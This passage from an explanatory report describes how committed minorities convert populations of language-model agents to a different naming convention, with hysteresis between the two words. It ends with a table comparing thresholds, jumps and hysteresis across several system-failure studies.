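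In the network with the largest hubs, the median was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they occupied the nodes with the fewest links. Averages over well-mixed groups would not show this difference. For most of the models, well-mixed populations were also harder to convert than networks with randomly placed minorities.

The team tested switches in both directions. In well-mixed populations based on the model QwQ-32B, the median minority needed to displace the preferred word was 44%, compared with 23% for the other word. With no committed agents, most populations kept whichever word they started with, so both states are stable and a population's current word depends on its history. A population that had switched would therefore not switch back just because the minority left. This amounts to hysteresis, although the team started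 each run with a population already set to agree on a word and did not convert the same population twice. Some populations based on a Llama model were exceptions and abandoned certain words without any pressure.

The agents' choice of word is a harmless convention, and neither option is a failure. Whether a false belief about a task would be as stable depends on how often agents check it against evidence, and the word game includes no such checks.

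### Which results show a threshold, a jump or hysteresis

| Result | Threshold | Jump | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database experiment by Huang and colleagues | Measured, in the size and length of the trigger | Yes, completed requests fell by about 90% | Two states at the same load, gap not measured |
| Twitter service, reported by Huang and colleagues | Not measured | No, the success rate fell over many minutes | Yes, the service kept failing at a load it had handled before |
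| Server manager in the report by AWS | Not measured | Not reported | Likely, from the sequence of events |
| Language-model engine tested by Zhang and Wang | Between bursts of 1.5 and 2.7 times capacity | Yes, from normal service to no answers | Two states at the same load, gap not measured |
| Code changes studied by Russo | Calculated, but the actual q is unknown | None predicted | None predicted |
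| Agent groups tested by Xie and colleagues | Calculated, but not tested from below | Not tested | Not tested |
| Word choice simulated by Passaro and colleagues | Measured, in the size of the minority | The population switches words, but the team measured only how often | Yes, in most populations, from runs in both directions |
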